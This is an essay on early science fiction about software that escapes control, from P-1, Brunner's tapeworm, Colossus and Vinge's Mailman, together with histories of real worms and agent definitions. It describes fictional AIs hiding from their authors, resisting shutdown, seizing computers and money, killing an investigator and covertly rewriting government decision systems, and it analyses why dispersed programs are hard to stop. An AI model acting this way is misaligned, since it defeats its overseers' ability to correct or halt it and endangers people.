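# Early science fiction about software that gains power and escapes control

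## What is a runaway program, and what was a software agent?

Between about 1970 and 1999, some science fiction writers imagined computer programs that spread through networks, collected money, machines or influence that nobody had given them, and stopped obeying the people who wrote them. The best known are Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981) and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). All four stories appeared before the public could buy internet access, and decades before companies began to sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Researchers who study AI risks have since returned to such stories, partly because some of the plots resemble problems they now work on, and partly because today's AI systems learn from huge amounts of text, including this kind of fiction.

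### The runaway program

Here, a "runaway program" is fictional software that acts outside its makers' control and gains resources or influence nobody granted it. It has no body and can run on machines its makers do not own. P-1 is the plainest case. SF Encyclopedia's *Ryan, Thomas J* describes it as a program that outgrows its design and seeks power by setting up subordinate versions of itself across the telecommunications network.

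Most robot stories fall outside this definition. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", artificial workers kill nearly all of humanity, but each worker is one body in one place, so people can count them, lock them out or smash them. A program can keep running on other computers after one is destroyed. Writers came to the idea of such a program fairly late. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* traces the "mechanical brains" of early fiction to stories about mechanical men, which may explain the delay.

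Stories about a single giant machine also fall outside the definition. The machine may have enormous power, but people gave it that power, and it stays where they built it. H. Bruce Franklin's survey *Computers in Fiction* begins its account of these stories with E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in underground cells and one global machine meets every physical need except sex. When the machine breaks down, civilization ends. The story is about dependence on machines, which Franklin calls a commonplace of the genre by the 1930s.

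A runaway program, as defined here, does not need a mind. SF Encyclopedia observes that most writers would reserve the term "AI" for a self-aware machine, but a runaway program can be much simpler. The one in Gregory Benford's "The Scarred Man" (1970) has no inner life and simply telephones other computers and copies itself into them.

*Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, is hard to classify. A future North American government gives a computer inside the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of its nuclear weapons because it believes an unemotional machine will keep the peace better than politicians. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a direct line to it. Both governments agree, then cut the line when the two machines begin exchanging scientific theories faster than anyone can follow. Each computer fires a missile at the other's country and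 refuses to intercept the incoming one until the line is back. The leaders restore it, but the explosions still kill thousands.

Charles Forbin, who built Colossus, then plots with Guardian's designer to disable the warheads during routine maintenance. The computers have the designer killed. Colossus finds a warhead the conspirators have tampered with, detonates it in its silo and destroys Los Angeles as punishment. By then it has announced that it rules the world, and it assures Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it. Forbin answers "Never!", and the book ends with "Never?"

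Colossus gains influence nobody granted it, since the government gave it missiles but not the right to govern. However, the missiles were most of what it needed to gain that influence. It also stays in its mountain installation, and its link to Guardian is the closest it comes to running on somebody else's hardware. It belongs with the runaway programs mainly because the story has no saboteur. *Science Fiction Filmsite* contrasts two films on this point. In *Gog* (1954), Russian agents alter a computer's program to turn it against its makers, whereas in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the adaptation of Jones's novel, the machine turns on its makers without outside help.

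### Two forerunners

Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) is one of two short stories that came close to the idea before 1970. In it, every home has a "logic", a screen with keys that fetches facts, calls and programmes from a shared data store called the tank. A tiny manufacturing fault gives one logic, Joe, the ambition to do its job better. Joe switches off the censor circuits for the whole network, and every logic begins to answer any question, including how to poison a wife or rob a bank. The engineers dare not shut down the tank because all business runs through it. A repairman asks a public logic where such a capable machine might be, gets the address, unplugs Joe and hides it in the cellar, though he is half tempted to turn it on again.

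Joe reaches into every home in the country and yet sits in one box. When the family that owns it turns it off on the first evening, the trouble stops everywhere at once. Later writers removed that convenience. (Murray Leinster was a pen name. The story first ran in the magazine *Astounding* under the author's real name, Will F. Jenkins, as the copyright page of Leinster's 2005 collection records.)

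Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" appeared in *Playboy* in 1964, although History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* dates it to 1961. Satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into one network, which becomes conscious, rings every telephone on Earth and starts to interfere with banks, transport and weapons, much as a newborn baby flails. The engineers try to switch off the satellites, but they no longer respond. Unlike P-1 and most of the programs that followed, Clarke's intelligence has no author whose instructions it could disobey.

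### The computers behind the plots

The novels of the 1970s and early 1980s are based on a kind of computing that has mostly disappeared. The standard machine was the mainframe, a computer so large and expensive that a university, company or government department would own one and many people would share it. At first, programmers handed in stacks of punched cards, waited their turn, and came back hours later for the printout. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use the machine at once. The computer gave each user a fraction of a second in turn, cycling so fast that everyone at a terminal seemed to have it to themselves.

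A control program called the operating system determined whose work ran next, how much memory it got and which files it could open. Much of the fiction depends on this arrangement, because a program that could alter the operating system could give itself time and storage and leave no trace of either in the accounts. In the TV series *The Machine That Changed the World*, the computer scientist Alan Kay credited John McCarthy of MIT with early memos in favour of time-sharing and with a longer-range vision of "information utilities" that would supply knowledge as power stations supply electricity. But Kay also remarked that under time-sharing the institution still owned the mainframe.

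People could connect to a mainframe by telephone. A modem turned a computer's digital signals into tones and back again, so a terminal or another computer could dial in over lines built for speech. The Digital Antiquarian, a history of computing, notes that this physical network is much older than the computers it came to connect. Connections were slow. A common modem of the 1970s carried 300 bits a second, or about 30 characters, so a program of a million characters would have taken more than nine hours to send. Even so, anyone with the right number and a password could get in from anywhere, and so could a program that had both. In a paper for a 1970 conference, McCarthy (1972) discussed giving every home a terminal with a keyboard and a screen that could show a page of print, which is close to the device that Leinster's 1946 story put in every living room.

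The ARPANET, funded by the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, removed the need to dial. In late 1969 it joined computers at four sites in California and Utah by permanent lines. Small dedicated computers at each site cut messages into short blocks, or packets, and passed them from site to site. The lines carried 50,000 bits a second, so the same million-character program could cross one in under three minutes. The network grew through the 1970s, mainly among universities, military sites and defence contractors. A novelist could use it to imagine a world in which important computers were always connected and only a few specialists understood how.

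### From advice taker to agent

While novelists were imagining programs that pursued their own ends, computer scientists had begun using the word "agent" for a program that would serve its user. In a 1984 article for *Scientific American*, Kay traced the idea to McCarthy in the mid-1950s and the word to Oliver Selfridge, another MIT researcher, a few years later. The two had in mind a system that would take a goal, work out the necessary computer operations and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck. Kay called it a "soft robot" that lived inside the computer's world.

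McCarthy's version was the "advice taker", described in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). The program would hold facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In McCarthy's example, it is given the facts that its user is at a desk at home, the car is also at home and the user wants to be at the airport. It deduces that the user should walk to the car and drive. People would improve the program's behaviour by giving it new facts instead of rewriting its code. In the television interview, Kay connected the same idea to the information utilities. With so much knowledge available, he said, people would need an entity that was perhaps less clever than they were but expert at finding things.

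By the mid-1990s, "agent" had become a fashionable and vague term. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about ten definitions and found little agreement among them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook counted as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which, read loosely, includes every program with an input and an output. Under the definition in an IBM white paper, the program had to act on behalf of a user. Another definition limited agents to things that act "in the real world", which excluded software.

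Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. They concluded that a payroll program is not an agent, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request usually does not qualify either, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types may. They accepted that a definition this broad also includes thermostats. They divided software agents into computer viruses, programs that do a job, and programs that entertain.

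Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" does not imply rebellion, since the agenda may come from the program's designer. They also pointed out that "agent" in everyday use can mean either one who acts or one who acts for somebody else with permission. McCarthy, Selfridge and IBM wanted agents of the second kind. A runaway program in fiction often starts out with permission and keeps acting after that permission has lapsed. Franklin and Graesser saw a mild real version of this in programs that move between machines, and warned that users might be unable to call such agents back from the internet.

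Later definitions kept the same parts. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, an article in a US military journal, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) described a "goal-driven agent" as an autonomous system with a goal, sensors and effectors. They observed that real self-spreading programs, such as the Code Red worm of 2001, had done serious damage with simple goals that humans gave them and no hostility of their own. A software agent is a program, obedient or not, that pursues a goal over time by sensing and acting in its surroundings without step-by-step human direction.

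### Language-model agents

Most of the agents that companies sell in 2026 are built on large language models. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, a file of billions of learned numbers, and running it on another machine requires copying that file there. Developers produce the weights in two stages. In pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing. In post-training, developers adjust them further, using worked examples and rewards for good answers, so that the model follows instructions and replies in a consistent character, or persona, such as a named assistant. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers put it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list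 of the tools. The model writes out which tool to use and how, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the longer text to choose its next step. This repeats until the model finishes or somebody stops it. By Franklin and Graesser's test, the loop makes the model an agent because each action changes the text it receives next, while a model that answers one question and halts is closer to the payroll program.

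### The main works, 1970 to 1999

The selection below is mostly in English, with one Japanese manga. It leaves out films, and a reader of Russian, Polish or French science fiction would draw up a different list.

| Year | Work | The program |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Gregory Benford, "The Scarred Man" | A program named VIRUS spreads from computer to computer by telephone |
| 1972 | David Gerrold, *When HARLIE Was One* | A company's thinking machine schemes to keep its owners from switching it off |
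| 1975 | John Brunner, *The Shockwave Rider* | A fugitive programmer releases a "tapeworm" into a national data network |
| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* | A student's program takes over other people's mainframes |
| 1979 | James P. Hogan, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | Scientists let a learning program run a space station and try to shut it down |
| 1981 | Vernor Vinge, *True Names* | An unseen figure called the Mailman gathers power through the network |
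| 1984 | William Gibson, *Neuromancer* | An AI, Wintermute, recruits humans to remove the limits on it |
| 1984 | John Varley, "Press Enter■" | People who trace a hidden intelligence in linked computers die |
| 1984 | Joseph H. Delaney and Marc Stiegler, *Valentina: Soul in Sapphire* | A self-aware program on a world network seeks legal standing as a person |
| 1986 | Orson Scott Card, *Speaker for the Dead* | A mind named Jane lives unnoticed in an interstellar communications network |
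| 1989 | Dan Simmons, *Hyperion* | A society of AIs has broken with human rule and advises humanity for its own ends |
| 1989–1990 | Masamune Shirow, *The Ghost in the Shell* | A government hacking program declares itself a life form |
| 1992 | Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Researchers wake an ancient intelligence in an archive, and it overruns civilizations |
| 1995 | Robert J. Sawyer, *The Terminal Experiment* | Simulated copies of an engineer's mind escape into the network, and one kills |
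| 1997 | Astro Teller, *Exegesis* | A graduate student's program becomes aware and gets away from its author |

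## How do the programs spread from computer to computer?

In the oldest story in that table, Gregory Benford's "The Scarred Man" (1970), the program spreads only by telephone. Hidden in one company computer, it dials seven-digit numbers at random. If a person answers, it hangs up. If another computer of the same type answers, it passes on a copy of its instructions, and that computer starts dialling too.

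Computer scientists would now call this a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer across a network. A virus, in the strict sense, spreads by attaching copies of itself to other programs. Benford named his program VIRUS, though, and older fiction often uses "virus" for worms.

### VIRUS and VACCINE

"The Scarred Man" is about a swindle. Sapiro, the man of the title, and his brother-in-law Garner plant the program at ICS, the computer company where they work. Every infected machine steals a few seconds at random moments and bills them to whichever customer's account is running, so engineers blame faulty hardware. Sapiro and Garner then resign, set up as consultants and charge huge fees for a cure named VACCINE. Sooner or later an infected machine telephones a cured one and reinfects it, and the customer has to pay again.

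Garner eventually sells the secret to ICS. Sapiro escapes the company's killers, takes Garner's money, leaves him tied up for ICS to find and goes into hiding. As Nigel finishes the story, a scream comes from the back room. Nigel has sold Sapiro to ICS to cover gambling debts. The narrator ends with "I was free", which implies he is Garner.

Benford gives enough figures to check the scheme. Each machine makes a call about every twenty minutes, or 72 a day, and Garner expects to reach half the ICS computers in North America in five months. Seven digits allow ten million numbers, so a machine would take a long time to find another computer. Garner's estimate works out if roughly 8,000 of those numbers belong to suitable machines. Only about ninety machines would be infected halfway through the five months, and nearly all the spread would come in the last few weeks. Any self-copying program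 grows this way while it still has plenty of machines left to find, which helps explain why the characters in these stories notice so late.

The idea came from a real program, if Benford's memory is right. In *The Scarred Man Returns*, which reprints the story with a 1999 afterword, he recalls being a young physicist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, where stray pieces of "bad code" sometimes travelled between users. He wrote a few lines of Fortran that attached themselves to programs bound for a particular terminal. Within a day they had turned up in a lot of unrelated code, and he sent round a warning. He says he then did the same in messages to Los Alamos over the ARPANET. In a later essay for the *Future Tense* column of Communications of the ACM, he places the first experiment on the ARPANET too, in 1969. That date is hard to accept, because neither Livermore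 nor Los Alamos was among the four sites connected to the network that year. The experiment inside the laboratory is easier to believe, but it also relies on his own account.

Benford also says that "better writers like John Brunner and David Gerrold" picked up the idea from his story. The evidence is stronger for Gerrold. In *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), a novel mainly about a thinking machine that schemes to stay switched on, a character describes a program named VIRUS. It dials numbers at random until it reaches another computer, copies itself there and erases itself from the first. Benford's story had used the same name and random dialling two years earlier, so it probably influenced Gerrold. But the biological comparison is obvious, as Benford admits, and Gerrold could have thought of it independently.

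Whether Benford or Gerrold gets credit for the word "virus" depends on how strictly one reads Benford's story. 0xjet (2022) calls the story the first depiction of a computer virus in the modern sense. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, notes that the earliest example in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from Gerrold's novel. Benford uses VIRUS only as the name of one program, not as a word for a kind of program, but Mullins thinks the dictionary should at least cite the story in brackets.

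### Creeper

A real program, Creeper, was soon moving around the ARPANET. Sutherland and Thomas (1974) describe it as a demonstration in *Natural Communication with Computers*, a report by the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) to the agency that funded the network. Creeper could move between computers in the middle of a simple task, take its open files with it and carry on. BBN concluded that a running program need not belong to any particular machine. Its engineers then used the technique in an air traffic simulation whose parts could change computers while it ran.

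The first Creeper moved between computers without copying itself. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) reports that it would begin to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, and transfer itself there. Ray Tomlinson of BBN wrote a later version that sometimes left copies behind, and a second program, Reaper, searched for the copies and logged them out.

In an essay in Communications of the ACM, Benford wrote that Creeper infected the network from Livermore until annoyed users wrote Reaper to remove it. BBN's report is better evidence because the people who built Creeper wrote it at the time. They also maintained the operating system Creeper ran on, so it was never out of control on strangers' machines. There is no sign that Benford influenced Creeper, or that Gerrold or Brunner had heard of it.

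A program that arrives at a new computer has to log in, and the computer needs some way to check whose program it is. The fiction mostly skips this difficulty, but BBN's engineers ran into it, and the report lists it among the problems that Creeper brought out.

### Why nobody can recall Brunner's tapeworm

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is set in an early twenty-first-century United States that runs on a single data network. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, has fled a secret government school and uses the network to write himself new identities. He later releases a program called a "tapeworm" into the network, and it makes public what officials and companies have kept secret.

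Tapeworms are already common in the novel's world. Early in the book an enemy sets one on Haflinger, and it moves from one junction of the network to another whenever somebody enters his credit code. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (Cross, 2019) reproduces a passage in which Haflinger reckons that such a worm takes days, and sometimes weeks, to kill. But nobody can remove the last tapeworm he writes, and two speeches that Shoch and Hupp quote from the novel explain why.

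The worm is hard to remove partly because it keeps spare copies of its segments at other stations. If somebody deactivates a segment, a counterpart survives in storage elsewhere, and the worm sends a duplicate "head" to collect the pieces and put them back. If operators clean one station at a time, the rest of the worm restores what they removed. The worm also grows as it travels. A technician reports that it has passed a billion bits and adds whatever it takes in to itself, and Haflinger admits that he no longer knows exactly what it contains. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which would have taken more than five hours to send over an ARPANET line, or 39 days through a common modem of the period.

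The only remedy left is to demolish the network, which the country cannot run without. The engineers in Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" faced the same choice over whether to shut down the tank, but they could solve the problem by unplugging a single machine.

None of this takes any intelligence on the worm's part. It does not want to survive and cannot tell that anyone is hunting it. It follows a rule for repairing itself, and its author gave it no rule for stopping. Brunner saw computers in much the same way. They "will stick with what they were told to do", he said in a 1988 interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*

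Brunner may have got the idea from Benford, but this is less likely than in Gerrold's case. The two programs have different names, and Brunner's runs on a permanent network and repairs itself, while Benford's makes telephone calls. Benford's remark is weak evidence.

### The worms at Xerox

Brunner's effect on computing is much better documented. Around 1979, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, began to write programs that could use many computers at once. The laboratory had more than a hundred small machines called Altos on a local network, and most of them sat idle at night. *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) first described the work in May of that year, and a fuller paper followed in 1982.

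A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on its own Alto computer. A segment checked whether other Altos were free. When it found one, it sent a request for the machine to restart and load a copy of the worm. If a machine dropped out, the remaining segments found a replacement. The worm could spread only to machines that accepted its requests, because nothing on the network could take over an Alto that was running another program. The worms had no code for writing to a disk, so they could not damage files that a colleague had left in a machine.

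Most of the worms did small, useful jobs. One put a cartoon on screens around the building for people to see in the morning. Another telephoned users with wake-up calls, and kept the list of calls on several machines so that it would survive if one failed. A third tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

One night the researchers left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines. They could not tell where the surviving segments of the worm were, and some of the Alto computers were behind locked doors. They compared the situation to a scene from Brunner's novel, with workers running around the building after a worm that keeps moving.

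However, the researchers had built in an emergency stop. A separate program sent a message that stopped every worm, leaving a hundred dead machines around the building. The researchers then wrote a "worm watcher" that could restrict or shut down any worm that grew past a limit. After the early trouble, the worms ran reliably, one of them for more than a month.

A worm could also get out of control without a corrupted copy. If a cable fault cut the network in two, each segment of a two-segment worm would get no response from the other and start a new segment to replace it. Once the cable was working again, there were two worms. Self-repair, which makes Brunner's tapeworm indestructible, was in practice a common source of unwanted growth.

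The Xerox paper opens with a passage from *The Shockwave Rider*, and its acknowledgements credit a colleague, S. Weyer, with pointing out the novel's relevance when the experiments began. The name "worm" clearly comes from the novel, but Shoch and Hupp traced parts of the technique to the ARPANET, and they had earlier described a similar scheme using the film *The Blob* as their model. They thought Brunner's tapeworm was far beyond what they could build. They attributed the emergency stop to an "ill-formed but very real concern" about runaway growth. The novel may have contributed to that concern, but they do not say so.

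### *Bugs* and the Morris worm

Theodore Roszak's novel *Bugs* (1981) hardly belongs in this history, though it sometimes turns up there, because its bugs are insects rather than software. According to the Kirkus review of the novel (1981), a little girl with supernatural powers hears that a government computer has bugs, imagines insects, and makes them real. They travel electronically between data banks, chew through wires and bite people, and large parts of civilization collapse because workers are afraid to touch the machines. *The worm that invades computers*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in October 1981, reported that the Xerox program did essentially what Roszak's bugs did. The columnist was relying on the card that announced the book, which promised an "infestation of voracious bugs" in the world's computers.

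Roszak could have heard of the Xerox work, which was circulating more than a year before the novel came out, but there is no evidence that he had. The column also made the worm sound worse than it was by describing a program that destroyed whatever other computers were running. The Xerox worms used only machines that had signaled that they were idle.

A worm did reach strangers' computers seven years later. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* describes how it began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988 between machines that ran related versions of the Unix operating system. It reached thousands of them and disrupted the internet for days. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written the worm. He wanted to measure the size of the internet, and the worm got into about a tenth of it within 24 hours, according to an FBI account cited in Tom's Hardware's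 *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*. O'Reilly's *The Morris Worm* reports that a friend of Morris told a reporter it was a harmless experiment and that a programming error had made it spread as it did.

Morris had read Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*. His mother told reporters that it had been her teenage son's primer on computer viruses and was "one of the most tattered books" in his room. Brunner told the Los Angeles Times that he would like to give Morris dinner and ask him about computers. He accepted some responsibility, calling the novel "a gunpowder trail", but he also said, as he had before, that when it is "steam engine time" somebody is bound to invent the steam engine.

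His mother's recollection is good evidence that Morris knew the book, but weaker evidence that it made him write the program. By 1988 he could have learned about worms from computer scientists, and *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019) names the Xerox papers as another possible inspiration. Even if Morris took the idea from those papers, the word "worm" in their title came from Brunner. Scientific American claims more broadly that the novels of Brunner and Ryan helped to promote the idea of a self-copying program, which seems right for Brunner.

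Morris's worm had no equivalent of the Xerox stop message. Warnings had to travel over the network the worm had clogged, and O'Reilly notes that the one sent during the outbreak reached few people in time. Morris accidentally ended up with much the same problem as Haflinger, who gives his worm no means of recall because he never wants it back.

### How P-1 grows

Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* follows one self-copying program from its first lines of code until it can hold a conversation. Ryan had worked as a troubleshooter in the computer industry. Shoch and Hupp recommended the novel to their readers. It is unknown whether Ryan had read Brunner, whose book came out two years earlier.

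In 1974 Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo, becomes obsessed with taking over its IBM mainframe. He wants his program to run as the machine's supervisor, the part of the operating system that controls everything else. The staff catch him, and the university expels him.

A friend then tells Gregory about a *Scientific American* article on teaching matchboxes to play noughts and crosses, a real method that Martin Gardner described in the magazine in 1962. Each matchbox stands for a situation in the game and holds beads whose colours stand for possible moves. The player shakes the box for the current situation, draws a bead and makes that move. After a loss, the player removes a bead of the colour drawn from each box used in the game, and after a win adds one. Bad moves become rare, and eventually the boxes stop losing. Gregory applies the same principle to breaking into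 computers. He rents time on a commercial machine and gives his program a large stock of alternative routines. When one fails, the program tries others and records the result, and it eventually takes over the machine.

Next he writes a program whose main goal is to acquire storage on as many computers as it can reach without disturbing their normal work. Its second goal is to avoid detection, and it must delete itself entirely if the host computer's work requires that. One component works out what existing code does. Another writes new code for a given purpose, which the novel calls "creativity". Each time the program gets into another mainframe, it installs a copy of itself there and copies over everything it has learned, including from its failures. Benford's VIRUS differs in that its later copies are no better at their job than the first.

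Gregory releases the program in the early hours of 14 September 1974. Kirkus Reviews (1977) reports that it takes over 114 systems on the first day, while Donald Byrd's article in Byte (1981), which quotes the novel at length, says this takes two days. Gregory gets nervous and sends a routine to destroy the program. The routine fails, but the program stops answering him, so he assumes it has been destroyed and moves on.

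At this point, the program's instruction to hide conflicts with its instruction to delete itself when the host's interest requires it. It hides very well by refusing to answer its author, and the order to delete itself no longer has any effect. Nobody told it to resist Gregory, and at this stage the book doesn't describe it as having any thoughts about doing so.

Over the next two years it spreads through telephone links and the computers that switch calls, and at one point it controls 7,700 systems. It keeps a history file so that it can base new decisions on the results of old ones. It learns that power cuts and people are its main dangers. It also works out that the US government has a secret installation in West Virginia called Pi Delta, which has three very large linked computers and can run for long periods without outside supplies. Its attempt to look inside alerts the military, who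 start to hunt for the intruder.

By then Gregory is a programmer at an American company. One day the company's mainframe stops working and prints CALL GREGORY. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) dates this to late 1976, a little over two years after the release. Some summaries say three years, but the earlier date fits the dialogue, where the program mentions an engineering change of November 1976 as recent work. The program calls itself P-1, for "Privileged One", and speaks fluent English. To impress Gregory, it switches the computer off and on again, then remarks that switching it back on was the difficult part.

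P-1 wants Crysto, a new kind of very fast, very cold memory that the scientist Wilfred Hundley is developing. It needs people to get it, so it finds the money for Gregory and his wife Linda to set up a company and hire Hundley. Meanwhile Burke, a naval investigator, works out that the intruder at Pi Delta was a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and Hundley go to Pi Delta and persuade P-1 to serve as the site's security monitor, which gives it government-approved access to a building it had earlier failed to enter. P-1 compiles personality profiles of the people around it and concludes that Burke is dangerous. It then alters an air traffic controller's display so that the controller gives Burke's pilot an instruction that causes a fatal crash.

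The military decides to destroy P-1. P-1 tries to escape over microwave links, but soldiers wreck the antennas. It has explosives planted around the building and sets some off, until Gregory and the others convince it to let the soldiers in to avoid more deaths. The soldiers start laying charges in the computer room, and Gregory dies trying to stop them. P-1 then sets off the remaining explosives and destroys the site. Months later, Linda goes to the computer room at Waterloo and types "p 1". She is about to leave when the terminal prints "OOLCAY ITAY", Pig Latin for "cool it".

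### Dispersed or concentrated

When P-1 contacts Gregory, it reports control of 20,195 systems with 5,805 megabytes in all, according to Byte. P-1 took its first 114 systems in two days, doubling about every seven hours. The next seven and a half doublings, which bring it to 20,195, take more than two years, or about three and a half months each. Growth slows because P-1 has already taken nearly every computer in the country that it can reach and has to wait for companies to install more, not because it has become worse at breaking in.

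P-1's 5.8 gigabytes work out to 0.29 megabytes per captured mainframe, about a tenth of the memory of a large machine that a character describes early in the book. The Crysto unit would hold four gigabytes, about as much as P-1 has on 14,000 mainframes, in one room and with no telephone lines between its parts. That is less than P-1 already has, so moving there makes sense only if much of its current space holds duplicate copies or goes unused. This seems likely, since every captured mainframe needs its own copy of the program.

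P-1 gains speed from the move. Sending the contents of one average mainframe in the network would have taken more than two hours with a modem of the period, and 46 seconds even over an ARPANET line. If a thought drew on a few hundred machines, nearly all the time it took would have been spent sending data over telephone lines.

On the other hand, a program spread over 20,000 mainframes is very hard to kill. Its hunters would have to find and clean all the machines at about the same time, because any copy they missed could start again with everything the others had learned. Once the program has moved into one building, soldiers can surround it. Leaving would be hard because of the slow lines that gave it a reason to move in the first place: four gigabytes would take more than seven days to send over an ARPANET line. The microwave links at Pi Delta may be much faster, but soldiers could wreck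 the antennas in a few minutes.

Spreading a program across many machines does not protect every part of it equally. SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) quotes a passage in which the history file grows to 115 megabytes and needs two dozen systems to hold it. If each part exists only once, the file is less safe than it would be on a single machine, because losing any of the 24 would erase part of P-1's memory. If each machine has a one per cent chance of failing or being wiped in a given month, the chance of losing at least one is 21 per cent. Brunner's tapeworm avoids this problem by keeping a counterpart of every segment somewhere else. P-1 would have to do the same, which would take up a good deal of its storage.

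P-1 sees the danger, so it wants Pi Delta, a fortified site with its own power. The choice turns out badly because the site's owners can also attack it. The part of P-1 that answers Linda must have been somewhere else. Its answer is two words of Pig Latin, which is not enough to tell whether the whole mind escaped or only a fragment that remembers her.

### Was it plausible?

In his Byte article, Byrd mainly objected that no amount of hardware would have been enough for the plot. He suggested that Ryan could have set the book in the 1990s, with later IBM computers and a genius for a hero, but he estimated that P-1 already had about 250 times the memory and speed of the CYBER 205, the largest computer then in existence. A computer that tried to play perfect chess by examining every line of play would face some 10^120 possibilities, and a factor of 250 would make no practical difference. Byrd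 thought language was out of reach for a similar reason. P-1 reads Shakespeare, Faulkner and three daily newspapers, and he argued that without a teacher it could do little more than look the words up in a dictionary. He found Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* far more realistic because experts in that book train the machine on problems of increasing difficulty.

Byrd was right that the matchbox method works for little besides noughts and crosses, though he acknowledged that Ryan uses it only for the break-ins. He was wrong about language, because today's language models learn English mainly in pretraining, without anyone having to teach them grammar or the meanings of words. Some that can hold a sensible conversation would fit in P-1's four-gigabyte unit.

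The hardware objection that people wrongly credit to Byrd is the better one. The CYBER 205 could do at most about 400 million arithmetic operations a second. Running nonstop at 250 times that speed from its first day, P-1 could have done about 7 × 10^18 operations before it contacted Gregory. Training a language model that converses well typically takes more than 10^21 operations, at least a hundred times as many, and far more text than three newspapers print. Byrd's factor of 250 also treats 20,000 scattered mainframes as one computer, which ignores the telephone lines connecting them. P-1 might have had room to store a mind that could talk, but no method known today could have produced one on that hardware in two years.

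The program's spread is more believable than its ability to talk, because all the computers in the novel belong to one IBM family, and a method that works on one is likely to work on the others. The real programs depended on the same kind of uniformity. Creeper moved only between machines running the same operating system, the Xerox worms ran only on Altos, and Morris's worm needed related versions of Unix.

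Sheldon (2015), in *Fiction->History*, remembers that he knew a different manufacturer's mainframe well when he read the novel. He thought a takeover of that system would be impossible and assumed the same of the others. He found the networking reasonable, but he could not accept that large numbers of administrators never cross-checked anything, approved bills without looking at them and left doors unlocked. P-1 needs such people because it has to pay for a company and a laboratory without anyone asking where the money comes from.

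## How does the Mailman in True Names gain power unnoticed?

*True Names* (Vinge, 1981) is set in a future where computers do most of the administration. The US government has relied on automated planning for thirty years. Rules that officials once looked up in legal texts are now programs, or "decision modules", which work directly on the government's databases to allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy. Anyone who secretly rewrites a module changes what the government does without bribing or fooling any official. A program called the Mailman has been doing this for at least a year when the story begins.

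In *True Names*, a review in a Japanese computing magazine, Fukuchi (2019) says the novella's predictions include these machine-readable laws and the chance they give hackers to interfere with the real world. Vinge, a mathematician who taught computer science at San Diego State University, dated the manuscript June 1979 to January 1980. The novella is about 30,000 words long and first appeared as half of a double volume with George R. R. Martin's *Nightflyers*, according to SFcrowsnest's *True Names And The Opening Of The Cyberscience Frontier by Vernor Vinge*. The story takes place around 2020, judging by a remark that the ARPANET is more than half a century old.

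### The hackers and the blackmail

Hackers in the novella use electrodes on the scalp to enter the network, which they call the Other Plane. They see it as a landscape of swamps, forests and castles, where a safe route through several data networks might look like a row of stepping stones. The link carries only about 50,000 baud, roughly the speed of an ARPANET line, because the electrodes supply cues and the user's imagination fills in the rest. The best hackers call themselves warlocks and meet in a castle as the Coven. They hide their legal names even from each other, because anyone who learns a warlock's "true name" can blackmail them.

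Roger Pollack, who writes interactive novels in northern California, is known in the Coven as Mr. Slippery. Agents of the Department of Welfare guessed that some novelists must also be good hackers, started watching them, and found him. They come to his house. Their leader, Virginia, can send him to prison or take away his licence to use a computer, which would shut him out of 98 per cent of jobs. She wants him to find out who the Mailman is, and offers to let him keep an ordinary terminal and perhaps some of his graphics equipment if he succeeds.

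Pollack knows the Mailman as the dullest member of the Coven. It has no body on the Other Plane, only an old-fashioned teleprinter in a corner of the castle hall. Members type a message, and an hour or a week later the machine prints an answer of up to several thousand words. For a long time most members did not bother to read the answers.

### How the takeover works

The Mailman alters both the government's records and the modules that act on them. Each decision still comes from the usual system in the usual form, so the people who receive it have no reason to question it. The agents cannot work out which groups are benefiting.

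Pollack later searches the same files with far more computing power and finds that the Mailman has treated staff and money in the same way. Resources have gone to slightly odd places, and promotions and transfers have not quite followed the regulations. Each change is too small for an ordinary employee to notice, but together they have given one hidden interest control of Venezuela, large parts of Alaska and most of the economic base of the low-orbit satellite network.

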